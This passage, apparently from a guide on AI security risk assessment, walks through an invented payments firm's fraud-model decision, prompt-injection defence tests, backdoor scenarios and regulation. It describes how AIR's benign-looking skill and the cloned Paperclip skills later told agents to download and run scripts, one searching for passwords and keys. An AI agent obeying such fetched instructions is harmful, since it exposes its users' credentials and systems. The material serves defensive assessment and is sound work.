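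A firm that tested Gemini 4 Argon only with the weaker attackers would have recorded perfect protection. The researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model, so the 66% doesn't measure the protection of a finished product. Their injections also asked for harmless actions, which a model may be more likely to carry out than harmful ones.

#### From an attack test to a residual loss

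Suppose a hypothetical firm would lose £100,000 a year to prompt injection without any defence. Using MetaSecAlign's 2% gives a residual loss of £2,000, while using the 96% from the adaptive test gives £96,000. The right figure depends on who attacks, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters, for example, can still stop unsophisticated attackers. If half of the £100,000 came from people who adapt their attacks, the residual loss would be about £49,000.

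The analyst should record each test result with the attacker used, the number of attempts and the date. A failed attack is also weak evidence if the attacker never came close to succeeding. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a way to train agents to resist injection, describes an adaptive attack tool that made no progress against most of the defended models. The paper still claims robustness only against fixed attacks, because the tool received no signal it could use to improve.

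### Why some prompt injection risk always remains

National cyber agencies treat prompt injection as a risk that organisations can reduce but not remove. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form, and a database runs that text as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. This fix doesn't work for a language model, which receives instructions and data as one stream of text.

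David C concludes that prompt injection will "remain a residual risk" that no product can fully remove, and warns readers about any that claims to stop it. Designers should instead rely on limits that ordinary software enforces outside the model. For example, a model reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

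The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, takes a similar position. It says controls on an agent's inputs can "partially mitigate" many common risks, and recommends overlapping layers of protection. It advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also suggests having a second agent check new tasks against policy. This check may add little protection if both agents run on similar models.

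#### Defences built into the design

Some researchers make stronger claims for defences that enforce rules outside the model. Narisetty and colleagues compare several such defences. CaMeL and FIDES label data by its source and check the labels before the agent acts. Progent checks each action against rules about what the agent may do.

CaMeL's developers reported no successful injections of the kind it was designed to stop. The agent completed 77% of its tasks, against 84% without the defence. Progent's developers reported a drop in attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. Most of the evidence for such designs comes from fixed attacks, so Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent with a small model. Progent cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but they tried only one kind of adaptive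 attack on one weak model.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) also supports relying on ordinary code over the model's own judgement. It tested nine defensive set-ups with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks designed to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The filter's task was fairly easy, since the defender knew in advance which secrets to protect.

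Even a well-enforced rule can fail if it relies on a wrong label. If a user pastes hostile text into a request, a system that trusts its user will trust that text too. The CaMeL paper also showed that information could escape through side channels, indirect routes that the rules do not cover. An assessor can give these designs more credit than a filter that tries to recognise attacks, but should not set the residual risk to zero.

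### How SAFE-AI records what remains

Kressel and colleagues describe residual risk in words. A long table in SAFE-AI has a row for each threat, with an explanation, the relevant controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, a note on the residual risk and a related entry in MITRE ATLAS. These are some of the notes in summary:

| Threat | Residual risk |
|---|---|
| Model poisoning | Insiders can still do harm, and attacks may escape careful monitoring and testing because nobody knows every possible route. |
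| Data poisoning | The data that the organisation treats as correct may itself be incomplete or unrepresentative. |
| Tampering with outside models | An attacker may have compromised a trusted supplier without the supplier knowing. |
| Backdoors and malware | Third-party software may contain hidden ways in. |
| Power supply attacks | Little risk should remain if the organisation plans properly. |

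The notes explain how each threat could still cause harm after the organisation has applied the controls. Many also point to other threats that need attention. For example, several notes on access controls refer to the row on insiders, who already have access.

However, an organisation can't add these notes up or compare them with a limit in pounds. They are also general, written without knowledge of how well its controls work. The payments firm should put a similar note beside each of its own figures. For scenario A it might write "a flaw in the isolation or the loading software", and for B "fraudulent payments too small for the second check".

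### The payments firm's revised figures

The firm now tests its controls. The results, like the rest of the example, are invented. On the scoring server, the harmless test program can reach neither the database nor the internet, and the hash of the model file matches that of the converted copy. The firm keeps its estimate of a 95% cut for scenario A, because the test found no flaw but can't prove that none exists. In the forced-approval test for scenario B, the second check limits losses to about £4,000 a day, as planned.

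Monitoring does worse. The firm had expected it to halve the loss from scenario C, in which fraudsters learn what the model misses, because it had quickly spotted frauds replayed from past years. But when testers who know the system's warning signs alter their invented frauds to avoid them, monitoring cuts the loss by only a fifth, from £120,000 to £96,000. It saves £24,000 a year and costs £50,000, so the firm drops it.

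| | No controls | Planned | Measured, with monitoring | Measured, without monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A**: stolen customer data | £120,000 | £6,000 | £6,000 | £6,000 |
| **B**: hidden trigger | £100,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| **C**: fraudsters learn what the model misses | £120,000 | £60,000 | £96,000 | £120,000 |
| **Residual risk** | £340,000 | £86,000 | £122,000 | **£146,000** |
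| Cost of controls | £0 | £105,000 | £105,000 | **£55,000** |
| Risk and controls together | £340,000 | £191,000 | £227,000 | £201,000 |

Dropping monitoring raises the residual risk by £24,000 but makes the firm £26,000 a year better off on average. It doesn't change the figure for B, because the firm had already assumed that the theft would continue for 250 days. Scenario C now has no control, and the firm must record this.

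If the scenarios are independent, the remaining controls cut the chance of losing £3 million or more in a year from 5.9% to 0.2%. There is still about a 2% chance of a loss between £1 million and £1.4 million, mostly from B alone. The chance of a £400,000 loss from C alone is about 29%, almost the same as before.

Scenario C makes up 82% of the residual risk, so the uncertainty about C now matters most. If B's likelihood varies across the firm's range of 0.4% to 10%, the total is between £130,000 and £226,000. C's likelihood is based on ten years of records, which leaves a wider range for the total, from about £53,000 to £287,000. The firm records £146,000 as its residual risk and writes both ranges beside it.

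## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

With two controls in place, the payments firm's residual risk is £146,000 a year, and the firm must decide whether the fraud model is worth that risk. It values the model's benefits over its existing fraud checks at £250,000 a year, before subtracting the cost of controls and the expected losses. These benefits come from fewer false alarms, which mean less work for analysts and fewer customers who leave after the firm blocks a genuine payment. Before anyone began looking for a model, the board also set a limit that no new component may bring more than a 1% chance a year of losing over £2 million. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.

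The table compares four ways of using the model. "Isolation" includes the conversion to a safe file format. Net value is £250,000 minus the cost of controls and the residual risk.

| Controls | Cost of controls | Residual risk | Net value per year | Chance of losing over £2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £340,000 | −£90,000 | 5.9% |
| Isolation alone | £15,000 | £226,000 | £9,000 | 2.2% |
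| Isolation and second check | £55,000 | £146,000 | £49,000 | 0.2% |
| Isolation, second check and monitoring | £105,000 | £122,000 | £23,000 | 0.2% |

### A fixed tolerance

Under the board's limit, the payments firm can use the model only with both isolation and the second check. The second check alone wouldn't be enough, because scenario A (stolen customer data) would still have a 4% chance of costing £3 million.

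A fixed limit can keep a firm away from losses it couldn't survive. But it ignores the benefits, so a model no better than the firm's existing checks could pass. It also ignores losses just below the threshold. With both controls, the firm still has about a 2% chance of losing between £1 million and £1.4 million, none of which counts towards the 1%. An analyst who wants a component approved might be tempted to estimate its worst loss at £1.9 million. The board could make this harder by adding a second limit, such as a 5% chance of losing over £500,000. The model would also meet that limit, with a 2.2% chance.

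The risks allowed for single components also add up. If a firm uses ten components, each with an independent 1% chance per year of causing a loss over £2 million, it has nearly a 10% chance of at least one such loss in a year. The board should therefore decide how much risk the whole firm can bear and divide it among the components.

### Expected benefit against cost

A firm can instead accept a risk whenever the expected benefit is greater than the cost of controls plus the expected loss. By this rule, the payments firm could use the model with isolation alone, because it would gain £9,000 a year on average. However, the 2.2% chance of a very large loss would exceed the board's tolerance.

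The two rules disagree because of scenario B (the hidden trigger), which has a 2% chance each year of costing £5 million, or only £100,000 a year on average. A large bank could absorb that loss, so it has little reason to refuse the model and give up £9,000 a year. The tolerance is the better guide for a small firm that the loss could put out of business.

Adding the second check costs the payments firm £40,000 and saves it £80,000. The model then passes both rules, so the firm doesn't have to choose between them. When two rules give different results, it is worth looking for another control before debating which rule to follow.

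### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law has a stricter rule, usually known as ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". It goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed by a fall of rock. The court held that an employer must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A precaution is still required if its burden only slightly outweighs its benefit.

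The law sets no ratio of cost to benefit at which a cost becomes "grossly" disproportionate. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested factors of about 2 for low risks to the public and up to 10 for high ones. Suppose the payments firm used a factor of 3. Monitoring costs £50,000 and saves £24,000, a ratio of about 2.1, so the firm would have to keep it. The specialist backdoor scan costs £30,000 and would save £2,400 once the second check is in place, a ratio of 12.5, so the firm could refuse it.

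The firm dropped monitoring because it cost more than it saved, which is a sound reason if the firm itself bears the losses from scenario C (fraudsters learning what the model misses). ALARP favours precaution because the person who pays for safety is often not the person who gets hurt. If cardholders bore the fraud losses, the firm would have a good reason to spend £50,000 to spare them £24,000.

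ALARP is also incomplete, because a firm can satisfy it by taking every practicable precaution with a product that hardly anyone needs, while people still face the remaining risk.

### The best alternative

Under the other rules, the firm assesses the undocumented model by itself, but it could get much of the same benefit from the documented rival. Both models meet the board's limit and have a positive net value. The rival raises more false alarms, but after accounting for each model's controls and residual risk, it would be worth £55,000 a year, compared with £49,000 for the undocumented model, so the firm would do better to choose the rival.

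This comparison works only if the firm examines both options equally thoroughly. If a team spends months attacking the undocumented model but accepts the rival's model card as proof, it will find more faults in the undocumented model. The firm should also include keeping its existing checks, which has a net value of zero on this scale.

Most organisations can sensibly discard every option whose risk exceeds their tolerance, then choose the remaining option with the highest net value. If other people would suffer the harm, the organisation should also reduce the risk to a level as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

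### Who should accept the risk

The head of fraud operations wants the new model. That department will have fewer false alarms and get the credit if the model works, but other departments will bear most of the damage if thieves steal customer data. Someone outside fraud operations should therefore decide whether to accept the risk. The department should still supply evidence, because it knows the most about fraud.

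Giving the decision to the head of security could create the opposite problem. Someone who gets the blame for every break-in and no credit for better fraud detection has a reason to refuse too often. The best person to decide is senior enough to say no and is accountable for both the gains and the losses.

Under the Risk Management Framework that NIST wrote for US government agencies, an authorising official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This is a senior official or executive who takes responsibility for running a system at an acceptable level of risk. The official receives the security plan, the assessors' report and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. Staff can prepare the decision, but the official must make and sign it personally.

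The signed document gives the decision, any conditions and normally an expiry date. An agency that monitors a system continuously can replace the fixed date with regular reviews. The official may also refuse authorisation, in which case the system can't operate.

Conditions should be specific enough for someone to check. For example, the payments firm could require that the model never approve a large payment while the second check is switched off. "Use with care" is too vague to check. An expiry date is useful because temporary permission tends to become permanent when nobody has to renew it. The system should stop on that date unless the official signs again.

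The European Union has similar rules for cloud providers, online marketplaces and some other digital businesses. Their management bodies must accept the residual risks, or leave this to accountable people who have the authority to manage risk and who report back to them. The business must also record its reasons clearly enough for others to understand. It must separate conflicting duties. Staff who carry out independent security reviews can't report to the managers of the area they review, although a small business may find another way to keep its reviewers impartial. These rules don't cover payments firms, but a payments firm could copy them cheaply.

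A written decision also protects the person who signed it. After a disaster, people tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A record of the evidence, the estimates and the rejected alternatives lets a reviewer judge the decision by what the signer could have known at the time.

### What European law requires

#### The AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Paragraph 5, as published on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires that the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk both be "judged to be acceptable". A provider therefore can't offset an unacceptable risk from one hazard with an acceptable overall risk.

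The provider must eliminate or reduce the risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". It must also apply controls, where appropriate, to risks it can't eliminate, and give the organisations that use the system the information they need. Before release, it must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance.

Article 9 sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk and doesn't specify how much weight cost may carry. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino) criticised the first draft's approach as unworkable and supported amendments that would have let providers consider reasonableness and weigh costs against benefits. Legislators later softened the draft but didn't add an explicit reasonableness test to paragraph 5. Legal scholars still disagree about whether a provider may leave a risk in place because removing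 it would cost too much or because the system is very useful.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Legislators moved the dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

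The payments firm's model probably isn't a high-risk system, because Annex III's entry on credit scoring makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. If the firm later used the same scores to decide who gets a loan, it could lose that exception.

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

Article 13(5) of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to exercise due diligence when they build in third-party components, so that those components don't compromise the product's security. This includes free, open-source components that nobody sells. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must fix it in its own product and report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. If that is an anonymous hub account, the report may achieve nothing, but the manufacturer still has to deal with the vulnerability.

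The EU Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. Most other duties, including due diligence, start on 11 December 2027. These dates come from Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the European Commission adopted on 27 July.

The Act applies to software that a manufacturer supplies for users to run on their own systems. The payments firm runs the fraud model on its own servers for its own purposes, so the Act probably doesn't cover the model. In Sotiropoulos's version of the example, however, the finder is a vendor, which will have to comply if it sells fraud-detection software for banks in the EU to install.

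The vendor couldn't justify the remaining risk by pointing to a tolerance like the payments firm's 1%. Orrick explains that, under the guidance, manufacturers should assess risk against a legal threshold, "an appropriate level of cybersecurity", and not against their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If the available measures aren't enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it shows how the Commission reads the Act.

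The European Commission's draft of March 2026 described due diligence in two stages. The manufacturer works out what the product needs from the component, then verifies that the component provides it. The evidence can be the component maker's documents and, where appropriate, the manufacturer's own tests. A manufacturer whose product uses an undocumented fraud model would have to rely almost entirely on tests, and no test can rule out a backdoor. Its best argument would be that the product limits the damage even if an attacker chose every score.

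#### ETSI's higher level of risk

ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite controls (5.1.3-4). Read as a statement of fact, this warning is compatible with both laws, since neither requires a manufacturer or provider to remove all risk.

The warning does not justify a higher risk limit for AI. If AI components leave more risk than ordinary software and the limit stays the same, fewer of them will pass. An organisation may decide to accept more risk from AI because the benefits are greater, but it should raise its limit openly, before it has a particular component in mind. A vendor that follows ETSI could set a limit it is comfortable with and still fail to meet the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act.

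### Risk to people who did not agree to it

The £3 million cost of scenario A covers only the firm's own losses, not the harm to customers whose data the thieves copy. Suppose there are 100,000 of these customers, and each would value the trouble of replacing cards and watching for fraud at £20. That adds £2 million of harm. The expected cost to customers is £4,000 a year with isolation, compared with £80,000 without it. Including the £4,000 would lower the model's net value from £49,000 to £45,000.

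Adding customers' losses to the calculation is better than ignoring them, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The firm would get the £49,000, and that gain wouldn't compensate a customer who never heard of the model but might have to deal with a stolen identity.

Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, because any one cardholder could veto the system. The same rule would forbid driving, since drivers put pedestrians at risk without their consent. In 2003, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a middle position, that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

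Cardholders gain from better fraud detection because they lose less to criminals and, if the model is accurate, have fewer genuine payments blocked. But those benefits might not be shared fairly. If the model mostly blocks people who send money to relatives abroad, they bear most of the inconvenience while everyone else enjoys the protection. An average false-alarm rate would hide this, so the firm should compare false-alarm rates across customer groups.

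A firm can also take back some of the risk it places on cardholders by promising to refund every fraudulent payment quickly. The firm then bears the loss, so it has a financial reason to prevent fraud. Refunds work less well for stolen data, because they can't make an address or a date of birth private again.

### What disclosure can do

ETSI requires that end-users be told about a poorly documented component. When developers can't resolve a threat, ETSI also wants end-users to learn about it, preferably with a description of the risk, its possible effects and recommended actions (5.1.3-2). People who know about a risk can decide whether to take it, but this may not settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

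The recommended actions matter most. The payments firm could tell its fraud analysts that the model might approve payments containing a hidden trigger, and ask them to investigate customers' complaints even when the model gave the payment a good score. The analysts could then catch fraud they would otherwise miss.

Cardholders can do much less with the same information. Many don't know which firm checks their payments, and they can't inspect the model or choose another when they pay. A notice on the firm's website would tell them about a risk without giving them a way to avoid it, so the firm couldn't reasonably treat their silence as consent. The notice would still be useful if it told them how to report a suspicious payment and get a refund.

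In its March draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the European Commission similarly said that manufacturers can't transfer the risk to users, and that information for users can't make up for faults in a product's design. Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a security company's commentary on the final guidance, gives the example of a control system with the warning "operate in trusted networks only". The warning can support a secure design, but it doesn't replace a login on the control interface.

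### When to refuse

If an organisation has tried every reasonable control and the risk is still above its tolerance or a legal limit, it should refuse the component. It should also refuse if a safer option offers nearly the same benefit. Both cases are fairly clear once somebody has done the calculation.

The decision is harder when the calculation depends on a number that nobody can estimate. If the possible loss is small, the organisation can try the component and learn from the result. If the loss would be severe and permanent, and would fall on people who can't avoid it, the organisation should refuse until it has better evidence or a control that works whatever the number is. For example, a hospital shouldn't let an undocumented model set drug doses if its only evidence of safety is an analyst's guess that a backdoor is unlikely.

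It is also a bad sign if no senior manager will sign the decision. The managers may be too cautious, or they may doubt the report's figures. The assessor should find out which before looking for someone who will sign.

An organization that refuses one use of a model may still accept another. The hospital could let researchers test the model on invented patient records. The payments firm could let the fraud model score payments but not approve them.

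### The payments firm's decision

The undocumented model passes the board's test comfortably. The chance of losing over £2 million is 0.2%, and it would stay below the 1% limit even if isolation cut the likelihood of scenario A by 80% rather than 95%. Raising the likelihood of scenario B to 10%, the top of the firm's range, would not change the chance of losing over £2 million, because the second check limits the loss in that scenario to about £1 million.

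Its net value is less convincing:

£250,000 − £55,000 − £146,000 = £49,000 a year

The rival is worth £55,000, so the firm should choose the rival.

A difference of £6,000 is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The firm estimates B's likelihood at 2% a year, and the undocumented model would be the better choice if the true figure were below 1.4%. But the firm could lose much more by choosing that model than it could gain. If B's likelihood were 0.4%, the undocumented model would be worth £65,000, or £10,000 more than the rival. If it were 10%, the model would lose the firm £31,000 a year and leave it £86,000 worse off than with the rival. Uncertainty about scenario C matters less to the choice, because fraudsters can learn the weaknesses of either model.

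Most of the factors left out of the calculation also favour the rival. Its maker can answer questions, and the firm wouldn't have to justify using a poorly documented model or explain that choice to its analysts. However, the rival will block more genuine payments. The £55,000 includes what those false alarms cost the firm, but not the annoyance to customers who stay.

The firm would have chosen differently if it had relied on its plans. With all three controls working as expected, the calculation was:

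£250,000 − £105,000 − £86,000 = £59,000 a year

That is £4,000 more than the rival, but it relies on the planned savings from monitoring, which the tests didn't confirm. The option with the highest estimate is likely to be overestimated, especially when the estimates rest on untested controls. The firm has also tested the rival's controls, so it can compare measured results for both options.

The chief operating officer, who is responsible for both fraud losses and customer service, signs the decision. The firm will not use the undocumented model for live payments, but may use the rival for 12 months as long as the second check stays in place for large payments. The firm keeps its assessment of the undocumented model in case the maker later produces training records that the firm can check.

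## Keeping the assessment valid after deployment

The payments firm's 12-month approval of the documented rival covers one version of the model, in one configuration, with one set of data and permissions. If the firm or its supplier changes any of these, the test results may no longer apply. The approval can also go out of date without any change to the system if researchers publish a new attack or an incident proves an estimate wrong.

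| What changes | Example | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The supplier retrains the model on newer payments | The record and the tests, then the residual risk |
| A hosted model, without notice | A chatbot's answers become shorter overnight | Ask the supplier what changed, and treat the model as a new version until it answers |
| Permissions or data | The scoring server gains access to customers' addresses | The scenarios, starting with what the server could now leak |
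| Use | The firm uses fraud scores to decide who gets a loan | The whole assessment, including the legal duties |
| Known attacks | Researchers find a way past checks like the firm's | The tests of the controls, using the new attack |
| An incident | Customers report frauds that the model approved | The estimates, and the tests of any control that should have stopped the fraud |
| The date | The 12 months end | The whole assessment, reusing any evidence that still holds |

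ETSI requires developers and system operators to deal with any security risks that arise when they add or update a setting, at any stage of the system's life (5.1.3-1.1). A new cut-off score for blocking payments would count as an updated setting, even though the model file stays the same. ETSI also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again (5.4.1-2). ETSI doesn't define "major", so the firm needs its own rule. The firm could repeat a standard set of tests whenever the model file's hash changes, and redo the whole assessment if the results differ.

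System operators must also tell end-users before updating a model (5.2.3-4). Operators can't do this if a supplier changes a hosted model without telling them.

### AIR's harmless skill

In June 2026, AIR, the security company that later published Plugin4Shell, reported an experiment with an agent skill offered as a way to build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. The skill contained no malicious code, but it instructed the agent to install Stitch's software by following the documentation at a web address that AIR controlled. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the file and found instructions to treat this documentation as "the ground truth" and not to bother the user with technicalities. The address was the only thing wrong with the file, since an honest author might write the same instructions for new software.

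According to The Hacker News (2026), the address led to Google's real documentation when the experiment began, and every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe. AIR submitted the skill to a popular collection on GitHub, which accepted it after a few days. AIR also advertised it on Instagram. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page at the address with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents this way, some of them on corporate accounts.

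Nobody else has confirmed that number, and AIR was launching a rival marketplace. There is stronger evidence for the method, because Hoppe traced the skill's submission, its review and the file itself on GitHub. SiliconANGLE reports that AIR also counted more than 17,800 public add-ons that take instructions from unverified outside sources. Most of these add-ons may be harmless, but whoever controls those sources could do what AIR did.

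### The cloned Paperclip skills

A real attacker used a similar delay in July 2026. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, published in August, gives the timeline:

- On 2 July, the attacker copied the public code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published it under a similar name.
- On 5 July, the copied skills appeared on skills.sh, a public registry. They were still identical to the originals.
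- On 11 July, the attacker added a setup guide that told agents to download and run a program. The program searched for passwords and keys in up to 127 places on a computer.
- On 2 August, the registry's owner and GitHub removed the skills, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

By then the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs. This total combines the install counts of many related skills, so it could count one user several times, and Zenity doesn't know how many people the attack harmed. Zenity sells security products, but it isn't the only source of evidence for this attack. Two other companies acted on its report, and other researchers had separately caught two malicious packages from the same attacker on PyPI, the main registry for Python software.

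They caught those packages within two hours. The packages were malicious from the start, whereas the skills had six days to collect installs while they were clean.

### Keeping the approved version

A firm that had made an internal copy of the Paperclip skills on 5 July would have been safe from the later change, because the attacker couldn't alter the firm's copy. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* recommends fixing the version of each skill in production, checking its hash at deployment and giving every update a full security review. If a request to Anthropic's service doesn't name a version, the service uses the latest one, so anyone in the workspace who uploads a new version immediately changes what the production agents run.

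An internal copy would not have stopped AIR, because the skill's file never changed and its hash would still have matched. The firm also has to block instructions that the agent fetches at run time. When reviewers find a link in a skill, they can save the linked page with the internal copy and point the skill to the saved page. Network rules can block other addresses, and the firm can allow installations only from its own repository. An agent that does research on the open web can't work under these network rules, but it rarely needs permission to install software.

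Pinning a component to an approved version blocks security patches as well as malicious updates. Someone must therefore review updates promptly, or the approved version will become dangerous as its vulnerabilities go unpatched.

#### Tools on other people's servers

A firm can't copy a tool that runs on its supplier's server. Many such tools use MCP, a protocol that connects AI agents to tools. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined 21,643 MCP servers. Half of those with several versions had changed what they advertised, two in five silently, and 370 had moved to a different host while keeping the same name. According to *MCP-38* (2026), the programs that connect agents to these servers don't alert users when a tool's definition changes.

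An unchanged version number is weak evidence that a component still behaves as it did when it was assessed. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same requests to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools gave different answers from day 22 onwards, while every server kept reporting its original version. The researchers also simulated a malicious swap and checked each tool's behaviour when an agent tried to call it. The check cut the share of calls that returned corrupted values from 6.3% to 1.7%, and blocked 102 calls.

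Most changes are probably ordinary development. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6% of tools by the latest version. A firm with many tools can't reassess everything at each change. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed a registry for 89 days and found that rechecking only the tools that change often would miss changes to other tools. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content that the reviewers saw, and regularly checking every tool.

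### Repeating a fixed test set

The payments firm can run the same past payments through its model every month. If it runs the model on its own machines, the scores should match the earlier ones almost exactly. A larger difference means something has changed, perhaps the model file, a library or the code that prepares the data.

A fixed test can't detect changes in fraud itself, because it uses the same old payments each time. To detect them, the firm has to measure the model's accuracy on recent payments. It should also keep some known attacks in the fixed set, since an update can make a model more accurate but easier to fool.

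The test set has to be large enough to reveal a problem. Anthropic asks skill authors for three to five test queries each, which is enough to catch a skill that has stopped working. But a skill that fails 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing five independent tests.

### Detecting a change in a hosted model

A hosted model can change even when its supplier is honest. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them. Some suppliers may also substitute a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three unofficial resellers of well-known models and found evidence that some of their services weren't running the model they claimed.

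The customer has no model file to hash, and a language model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so researchers have developed statistical tests to detect changes. They report the accuracy of several of these tests on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means the test always rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one.

#### Watching the probabilities

Some APIs reveal the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent models the letter "x" and recorded these probabilities for the first token of the answer. They compared the averages from two periods, then pooled the readings and repeatedly split them at random into two groups. If the random groups rarely differ as much as the two periods did, the model has probably changed.

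The method scored 0.915 and would cost $0.14 a year for hourly checks at the prices of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Repeating 100 algebra questions scored 0.878 and would cost $332.

The researchers then watched 189 hosted services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, an average of 0.86 per service per year. They found none at OpenAI and 2.2 a year at Fireworks. No supplier confirmed a change; two declined to give details and two didn't reply. The method also has limited reach, because only 23% of the services they could access through OpenRouter, a large gateway, revealed the probabilities.

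#### Watching the text alone

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a test that needs only the model's text. It relies on prompts for which two answers are almost exactly tied:

1. The tester sets the model to its least random setting, sends it many short prompts and repeats each one three times.
2. The tester keeps five prompts that produced more than one answer, and samples each of these 50 times for reference.
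3. At each later check, the tester sends the five prompts three times each. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the ties, so one of the answers disappears.

This scored 0.9 and would cost $2.20 a year. In a 23-day trial on 53 services, the researchers found eight lasting changes. One supplier confirmed in its public log that it had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one.

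Both methods compare a model with its own past, so they can't detect that a supplier served the wrong model from the start. They also can't tell a harmless software update from a new backdoor. After a warning, the customer should question the supplier and repeat the fuller tests.

#### When only some requests go to another model

A supplier might send only a tenth of requests to a cheaper model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tested for this by running their own copy of the advertised model and measuring how unlikely it was to produce each answer. They adjusted for differences in suppliers' settings, then counted the answers that were still very unlikely.

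When a substitute model handled 10% of requests, they detected it from 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. They almost never detected it in long answers when it was the previous release of the same model, served from the model developer's platform. Even when that release handled a quarter of the requests, they caught it only 7% of the time.

False alarms were rare at most of the 26 honest services, but the rate reached 6.9% at one. A customer who tested that service every week would get three or four false alarms a year. The test also needs a model whose weights are public, so customers can't use it on closed models such as Claude.

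### Updating the estimates

Monitoring gives an organisation new evidence about its original estimates. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests starting with the rate of harm in the organisation's field and revising it as the organisation records its own incidents. *CENTRY* (2026) takes a similar approach to each component, starting with a belief about its safety before anyone uses it.

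Scenario C, in which fraudsters learn what the model misses, is the easiest to update. The firm based its 30% estimate on three outbreaks in ten years. If it uses the same figures for the rival, a year without an outbreak makes the record three in eleven, or 27%, and lowers the expected loss from £120,000 to £109,000. A year with one makes it four in eleven, or 36%, and raises the expected loss to £145,000.

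A quiet year is harder to interpret for scenario B, the hidden trigger. Suppose 1,000 firms each deployed a model like the undocumented one, with the same estimates. Fifty of the models would have a backdoor, and 20 of those would lead to fraud within a year. If every affected firm noticed the fraud immediately, the other 980 firms would have a quiet year, and 30 of their models would have a backdoor. For those 980 firms, the chance of a backdoor would fall from 5% to 3.1%, and the chance of a loss in the next year from 2% to 1.2%.

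But the payments firm assumed that the theft would continue for 250 days before anyone noticed. If the thefts began at random times, only about 6 of the 20 firms would have noticed by the end of the year. Of the 994 firms with nothing to report, 14 would already be losing money and about 12 more would start losing money in the next year. Each of the 994 would therefore have a 2.6% chance of a loss, higher than the original 2%. The firm shouldn't lower an estimate because no one has reported a problem, unless it would have heard about the problem by then.

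Tests of the controls often provide evidence before any incident occurs. If the monthly test showed that the second check cut the cost of B by 60% instead of 80%, the estimated residual loss for the undocumented model would double from £20,000 to £40,000.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) warns that raw counts can mislead too, because they also grow with use. If the firm handles twice as many payments and receives twice as many fraud reports, its model may be no worse. The firm should also reset its alarm thresholds after a major change, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends. A threshold that suited the old model may be too high or too low for the new one.

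### Rolling back

ETSI requires developers and system operators to create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan (5.2.2-5). For the fraud model, the plan would need:

- **A trigger and a person.** The firm decides in advance what level of unexplained fraud justifies a rollback, and names someone on each shift who can order it without calling a meeting.
- **Everything the old version needs.** This includes the model file and its hash, the settings, the libraries and the code that prepares the data. An old model can fail if it receives data in a new format.
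- **A fallback that doesn't use the model.** The firm has to keep its older fraud rules up to date and have enough analysts to handle the extra alarms.
- **A rehearsal.** The firm switches to the fallback at a quiet time and measures how long this takes.
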